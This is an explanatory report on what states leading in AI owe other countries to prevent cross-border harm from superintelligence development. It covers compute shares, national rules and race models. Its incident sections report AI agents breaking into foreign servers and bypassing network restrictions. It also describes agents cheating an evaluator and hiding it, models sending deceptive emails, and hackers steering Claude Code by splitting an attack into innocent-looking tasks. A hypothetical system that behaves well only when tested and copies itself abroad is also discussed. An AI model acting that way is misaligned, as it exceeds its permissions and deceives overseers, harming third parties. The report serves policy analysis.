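# Responsibilities of states leading in AI for preventing cross-border risk from unregulated superintelligence development

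## Which states lead in AI, and what they regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A leading state is one with companies developing frontier AI in its territory or under its jurisdiction. Companies in the United States and China do almost all of this work. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), nearly 150 countries have AI users, but two countries largely control the infrastructure. If something goes badly wrong with a model built in California or Beijing, much of the harm may fall on people who had no say over the company or its government. Whether leading states owe the rest of the world special care, and of what kind, is a question for moral philosophy and international law as much as for AI policy.

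Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody is known to have built one. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Operators can temporarily lose control of a much weaker system too, but with superintelligence the loss might be permanent.

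The argument for catastrophe starts from the fact that developers train a model on data and feedback instead of writing out its goals, so they cannot be sure which goals it has acquired. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more money and computers. One with slightly wrong goals would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and it might succeed if it were much better at strategy than its makers. Many researchers also worry that models that build their own successors could improve faster than anyone can check them. In September 2026, after a run of incidents and staff warnings, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* explains the alarm by saying that once models are more capable than their designers, people have "by definition" lost the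 ability to impose their will. This does not follow by definition, because ministers direct experts who know far more than they do, though that may work because the experts are human.

Others doubt nearly every step of this argument. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people who talk about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. In their view, people decide how much power a system gets, and organisations adopt new tools slowly enough to leave time for ordinary safety engineering. A separate view, that present methods will stall well short of superintelligence, has lost support as models have kept improving.

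### Two countries and their suppliers

The United States leads in AI, though the size of its lead depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, on which every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4, the strongest Chinese model it had tested by spring 2026, was about eight months behind.

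Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked higher on a public leaderboard than the model that had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 trailed the best US models at hacking, as reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable US models. The evaluators also gave it 41 known flaws in browser software to turn into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. These tests covered only hacking, so they do not show how far behind the model was at everything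 else. In November, however, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution still estimated the US labs' lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the title of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also suggests a US lead.

Some sources report much smaller gaps, of around 3%. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* gives a gap of 2.7% for March 2026 on Arena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The figure comes from dividing the best US model's rating, 1,503, by the best Chinese model's, 1,464. This ratio is meaningless because Arena's scale, like that of chess ratings, has no natural zero. The difference of 39 points is more useful. On a scale where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, the stronger model should win 1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) of the votes, or about 56%. Users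 therefore mildly preferred the American model on the questions they ask, but the Chinese model could still be many months behind on hard tasks. The "around 3 percent" gap that China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October deserves the same caution.

The United States and China are the leading states in AI under a definition of the frontier wide enough to be useful for questions of risk, and no third country comes close. If only the very best model counts, the United States leads alone. The wider definition makes more sense for risk because a model eight months behind the best is about as capable as the best model was eight months earlier. Using Epoch AI's database, the writer Dror Poleg finds that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models.

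Computing capacity, or compute, is more unevenly distributed than model quality. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), citing the same research, reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but relies more on weaker ones. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one. Smuggling makes any such ratio uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100s were smuggled into China through 2025, and its median estimate would be about a third of all the compute China has.

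The United States and China both depend on other countries for AI hardware. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, while the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. TSMC buys the machines that print circuits onto silicon from ASML in the Netherlands, the only commercial supplier of the most advanced kind. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory used alongside AI processors, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and much of the production equipment. A lack of memory alone can severely limit chip production. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

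So four states that host little or no frontier development could do a good deal to slow it. It is less clear how much of that leverage their governments hold. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, list 137 positions in the AI supply chain and distinguish where a company is headquartered from where it produces. Companies headquartered in Switzerland occupy nine positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one; for Vietnam the figures are one and four. They caution that neither a headquarters nor production by itself establishes government control. The same ambiguity applies to AI developers. Google DeepMind has an American parent but is headquartered in London, which gives Britain a stronger claim to be a leading state than its share of the world's compute would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and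 Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI compute, wherever the machines are located.

### Developed countries and leading ones

Climate agreements and trade rules often divide duties between developed and developing countries. For AI that line falls in the wrong place.

China calls itself a developing country. World Trade Organization (WTO) members can declare this status themselves because WTO agreements contain no legal definition of the term, as Lenk explains in *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*. The status brings longer transition periods and lighter commitments. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang said that China would seek no new benefits of this sort, but the government kept the label. It also left the special terms of its original accession unchanged, as Kanth (2025) reports in *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status*.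 A senior negotiator, Li Chenggang, said China was still the world's largest developing country, according to The Standard's *China will not seek new WTO special and differential treatment*. China's income is making that claim harder to support. Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group* gives national income per person as $14,230, just $145 short of the bank's high-income line.

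Most developed countries host no frontier developer. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 Germany, Japan and France, all once strong in supercomputing, had only marginal shares of the world's AI computing clusters, while the United States had about three-quarters and China 15%. France's Mistral builds capable models, but they are behind the frontier. A rule that made developed countries responsible for prevention would therefore apply to Portugal and New Zealand but not to China.

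Richer states tend to write the international rules on AI. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), examined seven major international AI governance initiatives. Members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, largely drove them, and 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none.

### What the law requires of frontier developers

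As of December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China forbids companies from building superintelligence, requires them to obtain a licence before training a frontier model, or sets a capability threshold at which training must stop. Superintelligence development is unregulated in that sense, but companies still have legal duties, which vary considerably by jurisdiction.

The main federal instrument in the United States is an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA) runs a classified benchmark of how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work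 with officials to choose those partners. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes this as vetting before public release, but the order's 30-day limit applies to the period before release to partners, which can come earlier. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Lawyers mostly agree that the order is voluntary on paper but differ somewhat on what it does in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats the order as formally voluntary but finds significant review machinery in it. A company that depends on federal goodwill may not feel free to decline. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) likens the order to the mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. The comparison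 is loose, because Biden's order required developers to report large training runs and safety test results. Neither order gave officials a veto.

The order does very little to restrain superintelligence because only cyber capability triggers designation. A model that could design its own successor or deceive its testers would escape designation if it were mediocre at hacking, though that combination is unlikely. The order's stated aims are national security and "global AI dominance", and people abroad benefit only indirectly, for instance when its clearinghouse for software flaws helps fix programs used worldwide. The US has stronger tools in its export controls, but these govern who may receive the technology.

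In America, binding AI rules come from individual U.S. states, and New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and it lists a model's escape from its developer's control among the causes. The definition doesn't limit victims to California, so a developer's plan arguably has to address deaths in other countries. But a company that honestly describes a grave risk may continue building, and only the state's attorney general can seek fines.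 New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws could be affected by a bipartisan federal draft from June, which Pillsbury says would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

The European Union hosts hardly any frontier development, yet its AI Act is the most demanding of these regimes. It applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice spells out these duties and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets the European Commission, from August 2026, fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever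 is higher, and have a model withdrawn from the market. PPC Land reports that the Commission obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos model by agreement two months before that date.

Even so, the Act regulates products. It exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and it is unclear how far it covers a model that a company uses only internally. A developer that trained a superintelligence in California and never offered it in the EU would face little risk of EU enforcement. The Act also defines systemic risk by its impact on the EU market. A user in Kenya benefits if a company sells the same, safer model everywhere, but the Act does not require the company to do so.

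China's binding AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company that offers such a service in mainland China must obey content rules. If the service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The Measures exempt research and development that does not serve the mainland public, so they do not limit what a laboratory in Hangzhou may train, and the users they protect are in China. Chinese standards bodies have written about loss of control, notably in the AI Safety Governance Framework, but that document is non-binding guidance.

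Countries that use AI developed elsewhere have begun to write their own rules. *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, by Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, surveys several of them. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and sector rules, India relies on non-binding guidelines, and Brazil has a risk-based bill pending in its Chamber of Deputies. Oweke considers such efforts a natural response to a technology "developed by a few but deployed to many". These rules can govern how a hospital in São Paulo uses a model, but they give Brazil and other such countries very little control over a foreign laboratory while it is training one.

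## How AI risk crosses borders

Spillover is harm or risk that AI development in one state creates for people in another. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own, can act on foreign computers over the internet. People abroad can obtain a model or misuse one remotely. A superintelligence that escaped its developer's control could affect every country at once. Agents have already broken into foreign systems and hackers have misused a foreign model, but the danger from superintelligence is still a forecast.

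### Agents on the internet

An AI agent can do harm in another country while its model runs on the developer's computers. Other software turns the model's text into actions, such as opening a web page or running a program, and a server abroad receives these actions as ordinary internet traffic. The developer can prevent a break-in by cutting off the agent's internet access or monitoring what it does, and the server's owner can prevent one by fixing the flaws that would let the agent in.

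Neither safeguard worked in Australia in June 2026. In an internal test, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it found a flaw in the site and got in without an account. It was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts of the breach differ by a day. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives the date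 as 18 July, a month too late.

OpenAI later told Australian officials that the agent had read some of the server's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access. The agent did retrieve some non-public data. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

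OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for 54 days. Its security team had found it by 12 August, Australian time, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Even if only one run in a hundred million ended in an intrusion, a billion runs would produce about ten. The company then took another four weeks to tell the Australian government. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the website, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email in a routine sweep on the afternoon of 11 September, began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived and three months after the agent got in.

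OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those 92 days of delay, and the Australian government for nine. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 84 days rather than 83 by using the American date for the entry and the Australian date for the email. Stone finds the choice of inbox shocking, because OpenAI had roughly 75 employees in Australia and had hired a lobbying firm with ready access to ministers' offices. Marles had also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before the government knew about the breach, though it is unclear what Altman knew at the time.

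Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with Altman. In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, Hollingworth (2026) reports that Albanese also described it in a speech at the United Nations, and that OpenAI's agents may have compromised three other Australian government systems. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems, set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, and why Australia's security agencies had not detected the breach themselves. The breach also strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

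The damage was slight, but Australia had very little control over what happened. It could and should have fixed the flaw in its website beforehand, but it could not have known that OpenAI, an American company, was running an unsafeguarded agent with internet access. It also depended on OpenAI to learn what the agent had done. Officials were not confident that they understood the intrusion until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. When Stone asked what the investigation had cost, nobody in the government could say. The US government could have required closer supervision, but its voluntary testing scheme covers models being prepared for release, and OpenAI was using this agent internally. This does not settle whether the United States bears any legal responsibility.

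Similar cases suggest that this was more than one unlucky test. Stone notes that OpenAI's review of old logs found attempted intrusions at several other sites, some of them belonging to the US government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as their own message board, which OpenAI had not disclosed. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported an admission by Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. During its cybersecurity tests, two American models had taken 19 actions to try to compromise real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models invented identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so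 they were not 19 separate failures. A British public body was running these American models when they acted on an American platform, which shows that harm can start outside the state where a model was developed.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-studied case happened almost entirely inside the United States. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating agents on cybersecurity problems in what it believed was a closed environment. In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents did all this, and then compromised parts of both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, without a human directing the individual steps. Hugging Face,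 a New York company with French founders, hosts AI models and datasets that developers around the world download.

According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company found no evidence of changes to its public models or its software supply chain. Such changes would have mattered far more to other countries, because a tampered model could reach users in dozens of them within hours. The agents were not choosing targets by nationality, so it was largely luck that the victim was another American company.

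The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members from all regions, devoted its first thematic brief to the loss of human control over AI. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio listed three conditions that researchers had long feared could together cause people to lose control of an AI system: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is capable enough to act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. Bengio said that all three had now come together in a real system. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. It gave no probability for a severe loss of control,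 but concluded that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

A government that mistakes an unintended AI attack for a deliberate one might retaliate. Hugging Face made this mistake, according to Open Forum's *Running amok*. The company suspected a deliberate attack by a frontier laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. It was right about the laboratory, but the attack was not deliberate. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, an article by Cory Alpert on the Medicare breach, points out that Australia would have seen the same intrusion by a Russian or Chinese company as a political act. Alpert also recounts an episode from September 2026 in which US forces prepared to intercept a ship they believed was carrying Chinese nuclear weapon components, until officials discovered that a chatbot had made up the intelligence. Australia had weeks to work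 out what had happened to its server, but leaders in a military crisis may have only minutes.

### Models copied or misused abroad

A frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are easy to move once somebody has access to them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in a little over two hours. Running such a model requires substantial hardware, but far less than training it.

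Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published the weights of their models. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and retrain it, including to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall these copies or see how people use them. It can prevent misuse only before publication, by testing the model and withholding it if it is dangerous, and only the developer's own government can require this. Other governments can regulate companies that use the model within their borders, but they cannot stop a criminal from using it in a third country.

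Published weights spread errors as well as dangerous abilities. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients inaccurate advice, the local company is fairly clearly responsible, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Many companies may build on the same model, so one defect can appear in hospitals, banks and government offices in several countries. Tran adds that countries with weak oversight may themselves become sources of harm to others. If so, risk does not flow only outward from the leading states. Poorer countries also value open models because they provide a capable system that no foreign company can switch off. A ban on publishing weights would deny this benefit to the people it was supposed to protect.

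Theft, like publication, puts a model in other people's hands, but the developer may not find out. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 distinct ways to steal a model, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They thought that companies could not yet defend themselves against the most capable states and would need their governments' help to do so. (A rival can also imitate a model without copying its weights by training on its outputs, which is known as distillation.) A leading state that carefully supervised its companies' testing but neglected their security could therefore still be the source of a catastrophe elsewhere.

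People can misuse an AI model from abroad without having their own copy of it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes hackers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and attributed it, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. The hackers got Claude Code to do the work by posing as employees of a legitimate security company and splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at perhaps four to six points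 in each operation. The AI sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down.

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but the group gained access anyway. Because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, the company was able to study the logs, close the accounts and warn the victims over about ten days. It would have had no such logs or accounts if the group had been running a stolen or published model. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little technical detail for anyone to verify its claims. If the attribution is right, two leading states share responsibility for the campaign, because China sponsored the group and the United States hosted the model it used.

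### An uncontrolled superintelligence

Loss of control over a superintelligence would probably begin inside its developer's data centre, perhaps before the public knew the system existed. Suppose training gave it goals somewhat different from those its developer intended, and it behaved well whenever it could tell people were testing it. The developer would then trust it with real work, such as writing the company's software or designing the next model, which would give it access to other computers, to money and to people it could persuade. It could use these to copy itself onto machines in other countries, or stay where it was and act over the internet as the Medicare agent did.

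The developer could prevent this most easily by not building the system, or by isolating it until the developer understood its goals. The host government could order either. Once the system was running, stopping it would depend on noticing the problem in time. To do that, developers rely heavily on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune reports that, in OpenAI's evaluations of its new model Astra, this reasoning revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour than the previous model's did.

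If copies of an AI system had spread to many countries, no single government could end the danger. Suppose copies were running in 20 countries and each government had a 95% chance of finding and shutting down every copy on its territory. If their outcomes were independent, the chance that all 20 succeeded would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. One surviving copy might be enough for the system to spread again. The title of Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) shows that such worries have reached the general press.

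Distance gives some protection against most other dangerous technologies. Fallout from a reactor accident, for example, generally thins out as it travels, which helps protect a country as remote as New Zealand. Distance would not protect New Zealand from a hostile superintelligence, which could attack a power grid in Auckland as easily as one in Ohio, or help somebody release a disease that travellers then carried around the world. A superintelligence could also do harm without attacking anyone. If governments and companies gradually handed decisions to systems they could no longer correct, the change would spread through ordinary trade, and each country would have strong commercial reasons to accept it.

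This chain of events could be interrupted. A superintelligence might need so much specialised hardware that it could run in only a few places. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so a US government that acted early might be able to cut off the system's power. That would make catastrophe less likely, but it would also make other countries depend on one government for their safety. The protection would weaken as developers learned to run capable models on fewer chips. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. Their weights kept running on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could still switch them off.

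### Sorting the harms by complexity and response time

Tran's classification of cross-border harms, which comes from the political scientist Louis Pauly, helps to show how different these cases are. It asks how complex a risk is, and how much time there is to respond to it and repair the damage. A risk has low complexity when the victims, the place and the amount of damage are easy to identify. That gives four categories:

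| Complexity | Time for response | Tran's examples from other fields | AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Short | Individual losses that private insurance covers | The Medicare breach; the Hugging Face incident |
| Low | Long | A nuclear generator accident | Patients harmed over years by one faulty medical chatbot |
| High | Short | A global financial crisis | The Claude Code campaign, at its edge; a sudden loss of control over a superintelligence |
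| High | Long | Environmental degradation | Defects in a widely copied model; a gradual loss of control |

Most of these placements are debatable. Each victim of the Claude Code campaign faced an ordinary break-in, which belongs in the first row. But the campaign as a whole reached several countries within weeks and called for a coordinated response, so it somewhat resembles a small financial crisis. The Medicare breach was simple once Australia knew about it, but Australia could not coordinate a response before then.

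The categories call for different institutions. Private insurers can price simple harms with known victims, though Tran warns that even these become difficult when courts disagree about which country's law applies. Sudden, complex crises need governments to act together quickly, and Tran thinks the high stakes can motivate them to do so, as they have in financial crises. Slow and diffuse harms are politically the hardest, because each state can leave others to pay for prevention. Tran also argues that AI will not fit into any one category. A single model may defame an Australian mayor, as ChatGPT allegedly did, and also contain a flaw that disrupts hospitals in ten countries.

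The scheme fits superintelligence badly. Both of its questions concern what happens after the harm, when somebody can still respond and compensate the victims. Tran includes catastrophic harms and says they would exceed the capacity of any single state. But a permanent loss of control might exceed the capacity of all states together, and then response time would hardly matter. Nearly all the useful work on such a risk has to happen beforehand, in the few places where developers are building the systems.

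### How much the incidents prove

Some critics think the UN panel has misread its main case. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI's system "did exactly what it was built to do". They say a harmful shortcut becomes the logical path when an agent has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and no enforced rules. They see a failure of security engineering and company oversight, and argue that calling the agent misaligned takes the blame off the people who built and ran it. They also object to treating an agent's written notes as a record of its motives, because a language model writes whatever is plausible given its training and input. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, although its headline also refers to researchers who want AI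 development to slow down.

There is good evidence that OpenAI was negligent. Stone cites a New York Times report that employees warned the company months before the Hugging Face incident that it was not monitoring its tests properly, and that it did not act on their warnings. OpenAI also took 54 days to notice that an agent had broken into a government server. A manufacturer that let a dangerous machine out of its factory in this way could not easily avoid responsibility by blaming the machine.

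But negligence does not rule out misalignment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the episode a textbook example of a problem safety researchers had described, in which a system rewarded in training for succeeding at tasks pursues success in ways its makers never wanted. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. They mean that its behaviour followed from its training and surroundings, and people who worry about misalignment agree. The worry also does not depend on the agent having a mind, because a system that its operator cannot predict or reliably stop can harm people whether or not it has real intentions.

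The two sides disagree more about what will happen with stronger systems. If carelessness explains all the incidents, better-sealed test environments and the threat of lawsuits should solve most of the problem and keep working as models improve. If training also tends to produce agents that look for ways around restrictions, test environments that contain today's agents may not contain much more capable ones. The incidents cannot settle this, because they all involved systems far short of superintelligence, and people regained control each time with modest losses.

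How much these incidents should change someone's estimate of AI risk depends on how likely they thought such incidents were beforehand. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity will eventually lose control of AI, and that incidents like these were 90% likely by now if it will and 60% likely if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the incidents should raise that 10% only to about 14%. If the same person had thought such incidents only 10% likely if humanity keeps control, the estimate should rise to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the incidents should change the views of Tucker and colleagues rather little, since careless companies would have produced break-ins either way. The incidents should have more effect on anyone who believed that such behaviour would appear only in contrived laboratory tests.

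The evidence for ordinary spillover across borders is much stronger because it requires no extrapolation. An agent from OpenAI, an American company, entered an Australian government server without anyone ordering it to. The Australian government was among the last to find out, after OpenAI searched its own logs and eventually sent an email. Nobody knows how many other agents have entered foreign systems while working for companies that have not checked their logs.

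## Why a leading state may take too little care

A state that hosts frontier AI development gets much of the profit, tax revenue and military advantage, while people everywhere share the risk. Suppose a project will bring its host state a gain of 2 units and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that does 100 units of damage worldwide. If the host would suffer 5% of the damage, its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × 0.05 = 0.5. Its expected net gain is therefore 1.5, so it proceeds, even though the expected loss for the world as a whole is 10.

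Economists call harm of this kind an externality, because it falls on people other than those who decide. The host in the example would proceed at any disaster risk below 40%, but would stop at 2% if it counted everyone's losses. Benefits cross borders too. If the project also gave other countries new medicines worth more than 8, it would be worth doing for the world as a whole. A government that counts only its own citizens' interests will sometimes be too cautious and sometimes too reckless, but the larger the possible disaster, the more likely the government is to be too reckless.

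### When the host would die too

The example fails for extinction, because the host would lose everything too. If it values its own survival at 1,000, a 10% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 100, which is 50 times the gain. Even a completely selfish state should therefore refuse any risk above 0.2%. That limit is still too high for the world as a whole. If everyone's survival together is worth 20,000, the limit should be 0.01%. But spillover alone cannot explain why a state would accept a 10% chance of its own destruction.

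A leading state may take too little care because its leaders think the risk is much lower than others do. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, says that no country would rush ahead if it understood this. It concedes that a country might do so if its leaders saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of death. Many informed people think the odds are at least that good, so better understanding may not produce agreement. The most optimistic government also tends to decide for everyone. If five states could each build a deadly system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

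Short terms in office can also weaken a leader's incentive to take care. If a 10% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, only about two percentage points of it fall within a four-year presidential term, while the investment boom is happening now. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of US GDP in 2027, and notes that AI stocks fell in the week the company heads called for a slowdown. A president who slowed AI would face the consequences before the next election.

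The third explanation is racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared catastrophe may not deter a racing state, however bad it is. In a simplified version of the argument, a state is sure that its rival will deploy a powerful system if it does not. Either system would cause a catastrophe with probability p, and each state would then lose D. A state that deploys first wins a prize V with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p. If it waits, it wins nothing and still loses D with probability p. Deploying is therefore better by (1 − p)V, regardless of the size of D. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Even a state that fully counts its own loss ignores its rival's, so it counts D when the two states together would lose 2D.

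The cancellation holds only if the rival would deploy anyway, and no more safely. With a prize of 2 and survival worth 1,000, waiting becomes the better choice if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by even 0.2 percentage points. To ignore a reduction of that size, a government would have to be extremely sure that waiting would make no difference. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the prize remains. Company heads did call for a slowdown after the incidents of 2026, but calling for one is much easier than slowing down.

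### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how a race can make everyone careless even when everyone would prefer to be safe. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

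A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose the same safety level s, and neither knows how capable either team is, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε. Each extra win has an expected payoff of s, so the team gains εs. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, disaster is now more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as s is above 1/2, and both teams end up at s = 1/2. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. It would have been 0.5 if both had chosen full safety.

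With n teams, the safety level is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, so five teams would choose a level of 1/5. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by skimping on safety.

Knowledge of capabilities can make things worse. If two bitter rivals know exactly how capable both are, the stronger one can afford only as much safety as its lead. With any more, the weaker team could drop all its precautions and win. The average lead is 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

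| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Both findings have exceptions. When enmity is lower, as in the last column, teams that know every team's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. When skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

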